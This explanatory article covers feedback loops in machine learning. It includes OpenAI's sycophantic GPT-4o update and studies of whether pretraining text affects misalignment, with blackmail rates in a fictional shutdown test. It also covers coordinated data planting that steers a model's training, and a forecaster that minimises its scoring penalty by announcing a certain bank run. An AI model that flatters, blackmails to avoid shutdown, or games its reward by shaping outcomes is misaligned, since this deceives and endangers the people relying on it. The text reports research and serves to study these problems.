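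OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

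The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some invented scores show how that can happen:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Combined, ratings count 20% | Combined, ratings count 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattery | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

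No individual score changes, but flattery wins as soon as the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that the ratings rewarded the wrong thing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

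OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the failure came from the ratings. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI says the model's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

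### Whether stories about bad AI produce bad AI

People can influence training data long before anyone rates an output. In pretraining, developers train a language model to continue huge amounts of text, some of which describes how AI systems behave. In post-training, they use examples, ratings and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act as an assistant. Some researchers worry that stories and warnings about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, could be self-fulfilling, because models trained on them could become misaligned. If so, developers could correct a model by choosing different text.

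Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one:

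| Training text | Scenarios that the artificial documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The documents about misaligned AI did only a little harm, and none in scenarios they didn't cover. After identical post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary model, which a simple theory of self-fulfilling stories can't explain.

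Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and trained each version only once. Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that large developers now use.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining text. The group, which publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, cites an experiment in which documents claiming that Claude cheats on tasks made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behavior removed most of the effect. The group adds that a single new story is a tiny part of a model's training text, and that worried developers can filter their data without asking everyone else to stop writing about the danger.

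A larger test supports part of this objection. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents of each kind on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. It added them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the good documents led to better answers than the bad ones, though the gap was smaller than in the original study. There was mostly no consistent difference on more realistic conversations or on tasks where the model acts by itself. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better. OpenAI suggests that training on these documents may make such failures more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behavior faster. It also cautions that it tried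 only one type of document, and perhaps too few.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In a fictional test where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later stage was aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The two studies also used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

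Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in their tests, but this only reduced misaligned behavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training on situations so close to the test can hide misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well on the tests with a small fraction of the data, and better on a broader assessment.

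A few contradictory examples can undo the effect of many documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of text about AI systems that follow a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. Then they gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest crew was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

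The 2% mattered so much partly because the other 98% fitted either rule. All 164 examples that distinguished fairness from profit favored profit. A few wrong corrections can therefore do great damage if the rest of the data don't show which rule is right, even though thousands of random errors might average out elsewhere. The charter documents also gave only weak guidance on rules that the practice examples didn't demonstrate. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

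Baines and colleagues used a simple artificial task and mostly trained each version once, and they expect the leading companies to have better methods. But their result shows that developers could easily miss such a change. In ordinary conversation, the model that now usually chose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

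## People who change their data on purpose

The researchers made the crew-assigning model favour profit by planting 164 examples in its training data. People outside a company can do something similar, because many systems learn from data that customers, drivers or job applicants supply about themselves. Some want to correct a prediction they think is wrong, and others want one that is better for them.

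### One person and a fixed rule

One person can rarely change what a model learns, since her record is one among thousands, but she may be able to change what it predicts about her. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury chooses a rule for classifying people. The Contestant learns about the rule and changes his data before he is classified if he would gain more than he loses by doing so. The Jury looks for a rule that will still classify him correctly according to his original data.

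Suppose a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 60, and a loan is worth $500 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their score by moving money between accounts, which costs them $50 a point and doesn't make them any more likely to repay. Everyone with a true score above 50 will reach 60. If the bank anticipates this and raises the cutoff to 70, only people with a true score above 60 will reach it. The bank approves the right people again, but an applicant with a true score of 61 has to waste $450 to get a loan she deserved anyway, and an applicant with the same score who doesn't know the trick is turned down.

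The bank also has to know how much money or effort it takes to gain a point. The 2015 paper gives efficient methods for finding a rule close to the best possible one when that amount follows certain patterns. For the general problem, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule.

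When many people adapt separately, they change the training data without meaning to. If the bank keeps its cutoff at 60, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 appears in its records at 60. More borrowers with that score default than before, so the retrained model rates honest applicants with a 60 as riskier. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) cites a 2011 study by Camacho and Conover of poverty scores, which governments use to allocate benefits. People adapted to the scores, and the statistical patterns behind them no longer held.

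### A group that changes what the model learns

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, turn the game around. Here people anticipate how a firm will train its model, and coordinate changes to their data so that the model learns what they want. The theory uses these quantities:

- α is the share of the training data that comes from participants.
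- The signal is a change that all participants make, such as putting an unusual dash in their résumés.
- The target label is the prediction they want the model to attach to the signal, such as "highly qualified".
- ξ is the share of unaltered data that carries the signal anyway.

Success, *S*, is the chance that the trained model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal. If the participants can change both their data and their labels, and the firm picks the best classifier for the resulting data, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give this lower limit:

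*S* ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

Suppose a platform trains a model on 100,000 résumés, and a group of 500 freelancers (0.5%) add the dash and the label "highly qualified" to theirs. If one in 10,000 of the other résumés already has the dash, success is at least 1 − 0.0001 × 0.995/0.005, or about 98%.

So few people can succeed because they only have to outnumber others who use the dash. There are 500 of them and about 10 outsiders, so the model has hardly any other evidence about what a dash means. In the worst case, each outside résumé cancels out one of the group's, which makes the group fail in 10 cases out of 500, or 2%. A more common signal requires a much larger group:

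| Other résumés with the signal | Guaranteed success for 500 participants | Participants who guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 990 |
| 1 in 100 | None | 9,100 |

If a firm learned every pattern in its data perfectly, as the formula assumes, one person could succeed with a signal nobody else uses. But a real model may well fail to learn a signal that appears only once in its data.

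Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, allow for imperfect models. For a single group, their limit is

*S* ≥ 1 − ξ × (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) × (1 − α)/α

The suboptimality gap, Δ, is the largest margin by which another label leads the target label among unaltered data with the signal. If 70% of the outside résumés with a dash have some other label and 20% have the target label, Δ is 0.5, and the guarantee rises to 99%. The term ε measures how far the model may be from the best classifier for its data. With ε at 0.1, the guarantee drops to 98.3%, because a poorly trained model picks up the group's pattern less reliably. (Hardt and colleagues corrected the role of ε in their own analysis in 2024.)

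Freelancers often can't choose their labels. In that case, only participants who already have the target label add the dash. The guarantee also depends on the lowest chance of the target label for any résumé. If that chance is 10%, 500 participants are guaranteed at least 84% success with a perfectly trained model, instead of 98%.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with IT skills. They could consistently steer the model by altering fewer than 125 résumés, inserting a rare dash every 20 words and changing the label. When they left the labels unchanged, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. The model then listed the skill for résumés with the dash but didn't reliably rank it first. Longer training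 made the model easier to steer, as did randomizing some of the labels, which weakened the competing patterns.

A label benefits the group only if the platform acts on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if a promotion raises revenue by β (the feedback coefficient for a yes-or-no prediction), participants gain at least *S* × β on average. This assumes that the signal itself doesn't affect their revenue. If a promoted freelancer earns an extra $200 a month, participants with 98% success gain at least $196 a month on average. If clients ignored promotions, participants would gain nothing even if they controlled the model completely.

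Outsiders may benefit without contributing, since anyone who hears about the dash can use it. Hardt and colleagues work out when joining is still worthwhile. Suppose the burden of joining equals a tenth of the full benefit, and outsiders get 80% of what participants get. Joining is then worthwhile only if success exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 50%. Above that level the group sustains itself, but until then somebody may have to subsidize the first participants.

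### Refusing orders and withholding data

People can also influence a system by declining to do something. In 2019, drivers for the food delivery service DoorDash organized #DeclineNow, a campaign to raise pay by turning down orders below a minimum payment. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) presents a mathematical model inspired by the campaign. In the model, collective action becomes less effective as the oversupply of drivers grows, and beyond a certain point more oversupply hurts participants faster than it hurts other drivers.

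A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 orders an evening, each driver can take one, and the platform offers $4. Participants refuse anything below $7, and the platform raises its offer to $7 for orders that nobody else takes:

| Drivers | Participants | Average pay before | Other drivers' average pay | Participants' average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $7.00 |
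| 150 | 80 | $2.67 | $4.00 | $2.63 |
| 150 | 40 | $2.67 | $3.64 | $0 |

If 40 of 150 drivers participate, the other 110 can fill every order, so the platform never has to raise its offer. If 80 participate, the platform does have to raise it, but the participants compete for only 30 orders. Sigg and colleagues suggest organizing in shifts to reduce the oversupply. If the 80 participants took turns so that 50 stayed home each evening, they would earn the same on average, but nobody would spend an evening waiting without getting an order.

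If the platform learns from past responses how much it has to offer, refusals can also change later offers. Whether they correct an error depends on why drivers refuse. Sigg and colleagues note that drivers often lose money on low-paid orders. When drivers accept these orders anyway, the platform learns to treat the pay as sufficient, and refusing would correct that error. But if a driver would work for $5 and holds out for $7, her refusals make the data less accurate about what she would accept, even if $7 is fairer pay.

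In a data strike, people withhold their data altogether. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues studied simulated strikes in 2019, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes strikes as one form of "data leverage", in which users use their data to influence a system. Deleting a record leaves the model nothing to learn from, unlike refusing an order, which still records that $4 wasn't enough.

Strikes therefore need many more people than planted signals do. If 500 of the 100,000 freelancers withdrew at random, the random error in an average calculated from the remaining data would grow by only 0.25%. If 50,000 withdrew, it would grow by 41%. A strike by a distinctive group could do more damage, but much of it would probably fall on that group. For example, if jazz fans delete their listening histories, a music service gets worse at recommending jazz.

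### Fans who add a song to their playlists

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who want a music service to recommend a little-known artist. The fans coordinate where to insert one of the artist's songs in their existing playlists. The method relies on most songs appearing in few playlists. Suppose a song appears in only 10 playlists, followed by a different song each time. If three fans put their artist's song right after it, their song becomes the one that most often follows it. Since a service recommends only its top few predictions, this small change can take a song from no recommendations to many.

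Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested their strategies on a model released publicly by a major streaming service. Simulated fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in the data.

Similar campaigns happen in real life. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (2025) mentions Taylor Swift fans who organized to promote new versions of her songs, and artists who add watermarks to protect their work from AI systems. Hardt and colleagues describe social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts so that the platform's algorithm won't promote the originals. These cases show that people can organize, and the résumé and playlist studies show that coordinated data can steer a model. But in those studies, researchers altered the data themselves, and no real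 platform retrained its model on the altered data. The #DeclineNow campaign was real, but the findings about oversupply come from the mathematical model.

### When a group's changes correct an error

A dash is unrelated to a freelancer's skill, so a model that learns to reward it becomes less accurate. Clients may hire less suitable people, and if the platform promotes a fixed number of freelancers, equally good ones without the dash lose their places. Hardt and colleagues regard collective action as a legitimate pursuit of the participants' interests, but the bound on its success is the same for underpaid workers and fraudsters. They acknowledge that collective action is technically related to data poisoning, in which attackers plant data to damage or control a model.

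Hardt and colleagues also describe a strategy for making a model ignore a feature, such as the length of a video or a sensitive demographic characteristic. Participants change only their label, replacing it with the most common one among people who match them on everything except that feature. They have to pool their data to find this label. The strategy could correct a model that relies on an irrelevant feature. The more the feature reveals about the label, the larger the group has to be, so a misleading pattern is hardest to remove when the data strongly support it.

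A group can also add facts that the records lack. In a hypothetical example from Battiloro and colleagues, a city uses official statistics and forum posts to predict what each neighborhood needs to adapt to climate change. Residents of a waterfront district document chronic flooding and coordinate their posts to request rain gardens. This serves their own interests, but it also corrects the prediction if the flooding is worse than the statistics show.

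The playlist campaign could do either. If the service rarely recommends a song, it gets little evidence of whether people like it, much as a bank learns nothing about applicants it rejects. More recommendations produce that evidence, and if listeners keep skipping the song, retraining on the skips could undo the fans' work. Each new recommendation also takes the place of another song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that these losses were spread across many artists and that recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same. But if the fans of every little-known artist did the same, much of the gain would probably cancel out.

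Rarity makes a signal effective but can also make it easier to detect. An analyst who notices that 500 of the 510 résumés with an odd dash have the same label can delete the dash from every résumé before training. Songs in real playlists are harder to filter because ordinary listeners add songs too. A firm can also use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record affects the model and adds random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* studies collective action under this kind of training. Each participant should have less effect, so a group would need more participants. But defenses against small groups may also suppress honest corrections, such as the loan officer's 50 loans to people the model had wrongly rejected.

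### Several groups at once

Groups with different goals can get in each other's way. With a perfectly trained model, Battiloro and colleagues' formula lowers a group's guaranteed success by up to

overlap × (share of participants with other target labels) / (the group's own share)

The overlap is the largest share of any other group's altered data that carries this group's signal. Suppose a second group of 500 freelancers wants a different label, and 2% of their résumés contain the first group's dash. The first group's guarantee then falls from 98% to 96%, or to 88% if the second group has 2,500 members. If two equally large groups choose the same dash for different labels, neither has any guarantee, but if they want the same label, the overlap doesn't lower either group's guarantee.

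In experiments by Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), summarized in Crowd Dynamics Lab's post, a group with nearly 100% success on its own could fall to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. Groups therefore have good reason to coordinate their signals even if they disagree about goals, though they may not know about each other.

Battiloro and colleagues assume that each group is a random sample of the population, which is unlikely for fans or neighborhood associations. They measure overall success both as an average weighted by group size and as the success of the worst-off group, because the average can be high even when a small group fails completely. The theory is still developing. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds noise to the setting with several groups, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) takes a statistical approach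 to it.

### Staff who adjust the inputs

Employees who enter the data can change a prediction on their own. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process in the United States, most of them in Virginia. Officers there interview defendants in jail and calculate a risk score, which leads to a recommendation to the judge.

Some inputs leave room for judgment. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, even informally. A colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described changing the entries for employment or drug history when a defendant was on the borderline between two recommendations, to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer sometimes kept the new result if it seemed legitimate.

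Changing an input can correct an error if the new entry is closer to the truth. But officers may also want a different result for reasons unrelated to the score's accuracy. One officer overrode recommendations to release people she thought were a danger to themselves, such as homeless heroin users. The score covers missed court dates and new arrests, so it could be accurate and still not address her concern. An open override leaves the inputs unchanged, but an officer who changes an input records the new value as a fact about the defendant.

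Riley didn't study retraining, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose courts release 1,000 employed and 1,000 unemployed defendants, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second miss a court date. Officers record 200 of the unemployed defendants as employed. In one version they choose people who seem reliable, only 8% of whom miss court, and in the other they choose at random:

| Entries | Missed court, recorded as employed | Missed court, recorded as unemployed |
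|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 20% |
| Officers change those of reliable people | 9.7% | 23% |
| Officers change those of random people | 11.7% | 20% |

If officers are good at spotting reliable people, the retrained model gives the remaining unemployed defendants a higher score than before, so helping 200 people harms the next unemployed defendant whose officer records their employment status accurately. If officers choose at random, the model underestimates the difference that employment makes.

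Developers could limit the damage if they knew which entries officers had changed. Riley classifies overrides partly by whether they leave a record. In Virginia, a formal override does, because officers must enter their own recommendation and justify it in writing. But under state guidelines, they should not override more than 15% of recommendations, and some get around the limit by describing a defendant's circumstances to the judge without a formal override. A strict limit on formal overrides may encourage officers to use methods that are harder to trace, including changes to the inputs. Kentucky calculates its scores in central call centers, which makes them more uniform, but its officers can still sway judges through the reports they write.

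## Keeping or reconstructing data the model has not influenced

A hospital that acts on a model's good predictions can mislead the next version of the model, just as a planted signal or an altered entry can. The hospital can keep some patients' data free of the model's influence, or try to work out afterwards what would have happened without the model.

### How a holdout group works

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, develop the first approach, using a score called ASPRE as their example. It estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors prescribe it mainly to women with high scores. Suppose the developers refit the score every five years:

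1. For most of that time, doctors calculate the score at each woman's first scan and use it to decide about aspirin.
2. Shortly before the refit, the developers choose some women at random. Nobody calculates a score for them.
3. These women get the best care that doctors can give without a score. Some still get aspirin, because older guidelines recommend it for them.
4. The developers fit the new model only to the held-out women, using their characteristics at the scan and whether they later developed pre-eclampsia.
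5. The new score replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

The developers wait until shortly before the refit because risks change over the years, and they want the newest data.

The new model's estimate of untreated risk still includes the effect of ordinary care. A holdout group wouldn't have exposed the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because held-out patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care.

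Women who got a score but no aspirin can't substitute for a holdout group, because most had low scores and some would have received aspirin under ordinary care. Patients whose doctors choose not to use the score may be a suitable substitute if both the patients and the doctors are typical.

Doctors who use the score for most of their patients may learn what raises it and apply that knowledge to the held-out ones. They may also have come to rely on the score and become worse at working without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having each doctor treat only scored patients or only held-out ones. This reduces the carryover between groups, but doctors differ from one another, so the comparison needs more patients.

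### How many people to hold out

If the holdout group is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many people go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of people and *n* is the number held out. The average loss per person, such as the number of complications, is *k*₁ without a score and *k*₂(*n*) with a score trained on *n* people.

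Suppose 10% of patients have complications without a score and 6% with a perfect one. Training on *n* patients instead of unlimited data adds 4/*n* to the 6%, so a score trained on 100 patients is no better than none. With 40,000 patients, the totals are:

| Held out | Complications, held out | Complications, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 2,686 | 2,736 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,496 | 2,596 |
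| 2,000 | 200 | 2,356 | 2,556 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 2,196 | 2,596 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 1,936 | 2,736 |

The best holdout size is 2,000 patients. Up to that point, holding out one more patient helps everyone else more than it harms that patient. Holding out 1,000 too few adds 40 complications, compared with about 13 for holding out 1,000 too many. This fits the paper's advice to err on the large side.

With four times as many patients, the best holdout size doubles to 4,000, so the held-out share falls from 5% to 2.5%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find the same square-root growth whenever the score's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the held-out share can be very small in large populations.

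They also show how the total cost grows if the developers can choose how often to update. Cost here means the extra harm compared with a perfect score that is always up to date. Under their assumptions, it can grow as slowly as *N* to the power 2/3. If the population becomes 1,000 times larger, the developers hold out 10 times as many people per update and update 10 times as often. The cost then has three parts, each of which grows a hundredfold:

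- There are 10 × 10 = 100 times as many held-out people.
- The error from limited training data is a tenth as large but affects 1,000 times as many people.
- The error from changes since the last update is also a tenth as large and affects 1,000 times as many people.

So the cost per person falls to a tenth. But if the developers never update the score, or if they retrain it on patients whose care it has influenced, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

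The result assumes that risks drift gradually and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error. It also requires increasingly frequent updates, which may be impossible when an outcome takes months to appear, as pre-eclampsia does. If the interval between updates is fixed, the total harm under the holdout method grows in proportion to the population, because every score goes out of date before it is replaced. But if the interval is short enough, a large population does almost as well as it would if the developers could observe untreated outcomes without withholding anyone's score.

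### The pre-eclampsia estimate

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, or about 400,000 over five years. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk, and that without the score doctors would identify these women about as accurately as existing guidelines allow.

The best holdout size is 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years is 8,172. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The two answers differ by about 3,000 women but only eight cases, so the exact size matters little near the best value.

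The numbers are illustrative, because the original ASPRE data aren't public and the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more training cases. The paper also gives two different rates of pre-eclampsia for women without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which imply roughly 15 to 30 additional cases among the 10,271 held-out women. Even this range may be too high, because the calculation seems to multiply the risk of treated women by 0.37 instead of 0.63, which exaggerates the benefit of aspirin.

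### Is it right to withhold a useful score?

A score might have protected the woman in each of those additional cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that holdout groups look ethically doubtful in medicine, but they argue that the alternatives are worse, because the score becomes inaccurate for everybody without a holdout group, whereas having one limits the harm to its members.

That reply compares totals and doesn't settle whether it is fair to make a few women bear the risk for the benefit of later patients. Doctors usually justify a randomized trial by saying that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, but they can't say this about a score that clearly works. The justification is stronger for an older score, because nobody can be sure that a five-year-old score still beats ordinary care. The method withholds the score just before an update, when the score is oldest and the justification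 is therefore strongest.

Whether a holdout group is acceptable also depends on how much is at stake for each person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider holdout groups easier to accept for tooth decay or minor sexually transmitted infections, where ordinary care often works well and a missed case is rarely serious. Their argument assumes that going without a score does only finite harm. A hospital that considers it unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score has to accept a less accurate score for everyone.

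The objection also assumes that the score helps. In the earlier radiotherapy example, patients with fast-growing tumors would have been better off in the holdout group, where they would still have received radiotherapy.

### Why scores and outcomes are not enough

A hospital that doesn't want to withhold scores might hope to calculate the untreated risk from its existing records. Suppose the influenza score says 10%, and 6% of the patients who got a warning have complications. Either of these explanations fits:

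| | Untreated risk | Complications the warnings prevent | Recorded complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings work | 10% | 40% of them | 6% |
| The risk has fallen | 6% | None | 6% |

The hospital should keep the old score in the first case and replace it in the second, but its records of scores and outcomes are identical in both cases. Data from more patients won't help the hospital tell the cases apart, because the two numbers would stay the same.

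Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the hospital knows exactly how much a score of any given accuracy helps on average. That knowledge gives only one equation, about the average patient, but each kind of patient has its own unknown untreated risk. Hardt's calculation from successive forecasts avoids this problem for simple loops, but only if nothing else changes between forecasts.

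### Estimating untreated risk from recorded treatments

Records of who got which treatment can help reconstruct data the model has not influenced. Suppose that, among women with the same recorded characteristics, 5% of those who take aspirin develop pre-eclampsia, compared with 8% of those who don't. The model gives these women a high risk score, so doctors give aspirin to 90% of them, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%. A model retrained on outcomes alone would learn the 5.3% rate.

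Now suppose a survey of doctors shows that without the score, they would have given aspirin to only 20% of such women. The untreated risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.4%. In general, the calculation is

P(*Y* | *X*, no score) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *A*) × P(*A* | *X*, no score)

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* the recorded characteristics and *A* the treatment, and the sum runs over the possible treatments.

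Unlike a holdout group, this method also gives the separate risks with and without aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin would rather know that it lowers the risk from 8% to 5% than that the risk under ordinary care is 7.4%. The same kind of comparison could, in principle, separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

But the calculation only works if some similar women get aspirin and others don't. If every woman above a cutoff takes it, nobody can estimate the 8%, just as the hospital that stopped offering ECMO to transplant patients couldn't find out how they would do on it. The estimate is possible if doctors depart from the score often enough and partly at random.

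Doctors rarely depart from the score's advice at random, which creates a harder problem when the records omit their reasons. Suppose half of the women have a family history of pre-eclampsia that is not recorded. Without aspirin, 12% of these women and 4% of the others would develop the condition. Aspirin lowers these risks to 7.5% and 2.5%. The doctors ask about family history and leave 100 women without aspirin, none of whom has one. The records then show a rate of 5.3% with aspirin and 4% without it, so aspirin appears to cause pre-eclampsia. Based on these rates, the estimated risk if the score had not been used is 4.3%. If the 200 women who would have had aspirin even without the score all had a family history, the true figure would be 7.1%.

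Recording family history would solve this, but using treatment data from before the score might not, because a score can change how much weight doctors give to facts that aren't in the records. A score can also prompt actions that nobody records, such as an extra phone call or a closer look at the next scan.

Xie and colleagues stress that actions in a time series also have delayed effects. A firm that restocks early changes both this week's sales and how much it has left to sell next week. They list other sources of the missing information, including simulators, explicit models of how a process develops, and deliberate changes to the rule for acting on a forecast. For example, a hospital could send warnings at a score of 8% in some randomly chosen clinics and at 12% in others. Only patients between the two cutoffs would be treated differently, so this withholds less help than a holdout group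 would, but it provides no new information about patients with the highest scores.

A hospital could make the response to each score predictable by prescribing exactly what doctors must do. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that this would remove doctors' discretion and, in the United Kingdom, bring the score under medical device rules. They expect causal methods to work well when the hospital can observe more about the patients or when risks don't drift. Otherwise, they consider a holdout group the soundest option.

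### Monitoring a model when people respond to it

Even a hospital that doesn't plan to retrain its model needs to know whether the model still works. In the influenza example, the gap between the predicted 10% and the recorded 6% could mean success or failure. A holdout group of patients with the same score tells the possibilities apart:

| Complications with warnings | Complications without warnings | Likely explanation |
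|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | The score is right and the warnings work |
| 6% | 6% | The score is too high and the warnings do nothing |
| 10% | 10% | The score is right but the warnings do nothing |
| 10% | 6% | The score is too high and the warnings do harm |

In the last case, the forecast of 10% looks perfectly accurate to anyone who checks it only against patients who got a warning.

The held-out group has to be large enough to show a difference in rates. With 1,000 held-out patients, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the hospital could easily distinguish 10% from 6%. With 100 patients, the standard error is three points, and the hospital often couldn't distinguish the two rates.

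Without a holdout group, the evidence is weaker. Davis and colleagues also suggest monitoring a model's inputs and tracking changes in guidelines and software that might affect them. Before any outcome is known, such checks can catch a fault like the one in Allegheny County, where zeros replaced real values. A hospital could also track how often doctors act on the warnings. If complications fall while the number of vaccinations stays the same, the warnings probably aren't the reason. Doctors may notice that a tool is failing before it shows up in the statistics, so Davis and colleagues recommend giving them a way to report it.

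For models that judge the quality of care, Davis and colleagues recommend updating at the widest relevant level, such as a whole country. If one hospital cuts its readmissions by a tenth, a national model still shows the improvement. A national update doesn't help if every hospital improves at once. Davis and colleagues list distinguishing outside changes from those caused by a model's own use as an open problem.

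### Why rewarding accuracy can reward a bad outcome

So far, the developers have been trying to find the right number. A separate problem arises if a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy and can account for how people will react to its forecasts, because it can then increase its reward by making the outcome easier to predict.

Economists and computer scientists reward forecasts with scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected score by stating what they believe. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is one example. The guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces back to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

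Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without this assumption. In one example, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

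The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. Applying squared error to this formula gives:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected error, so a system that minimized expected error would announce that a bank run is certain. The announcement would almost always cause one, but it would slightly overstate the risk, since the true chance after publication is 94.6%.

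### A system that earns rewards only for unread answers

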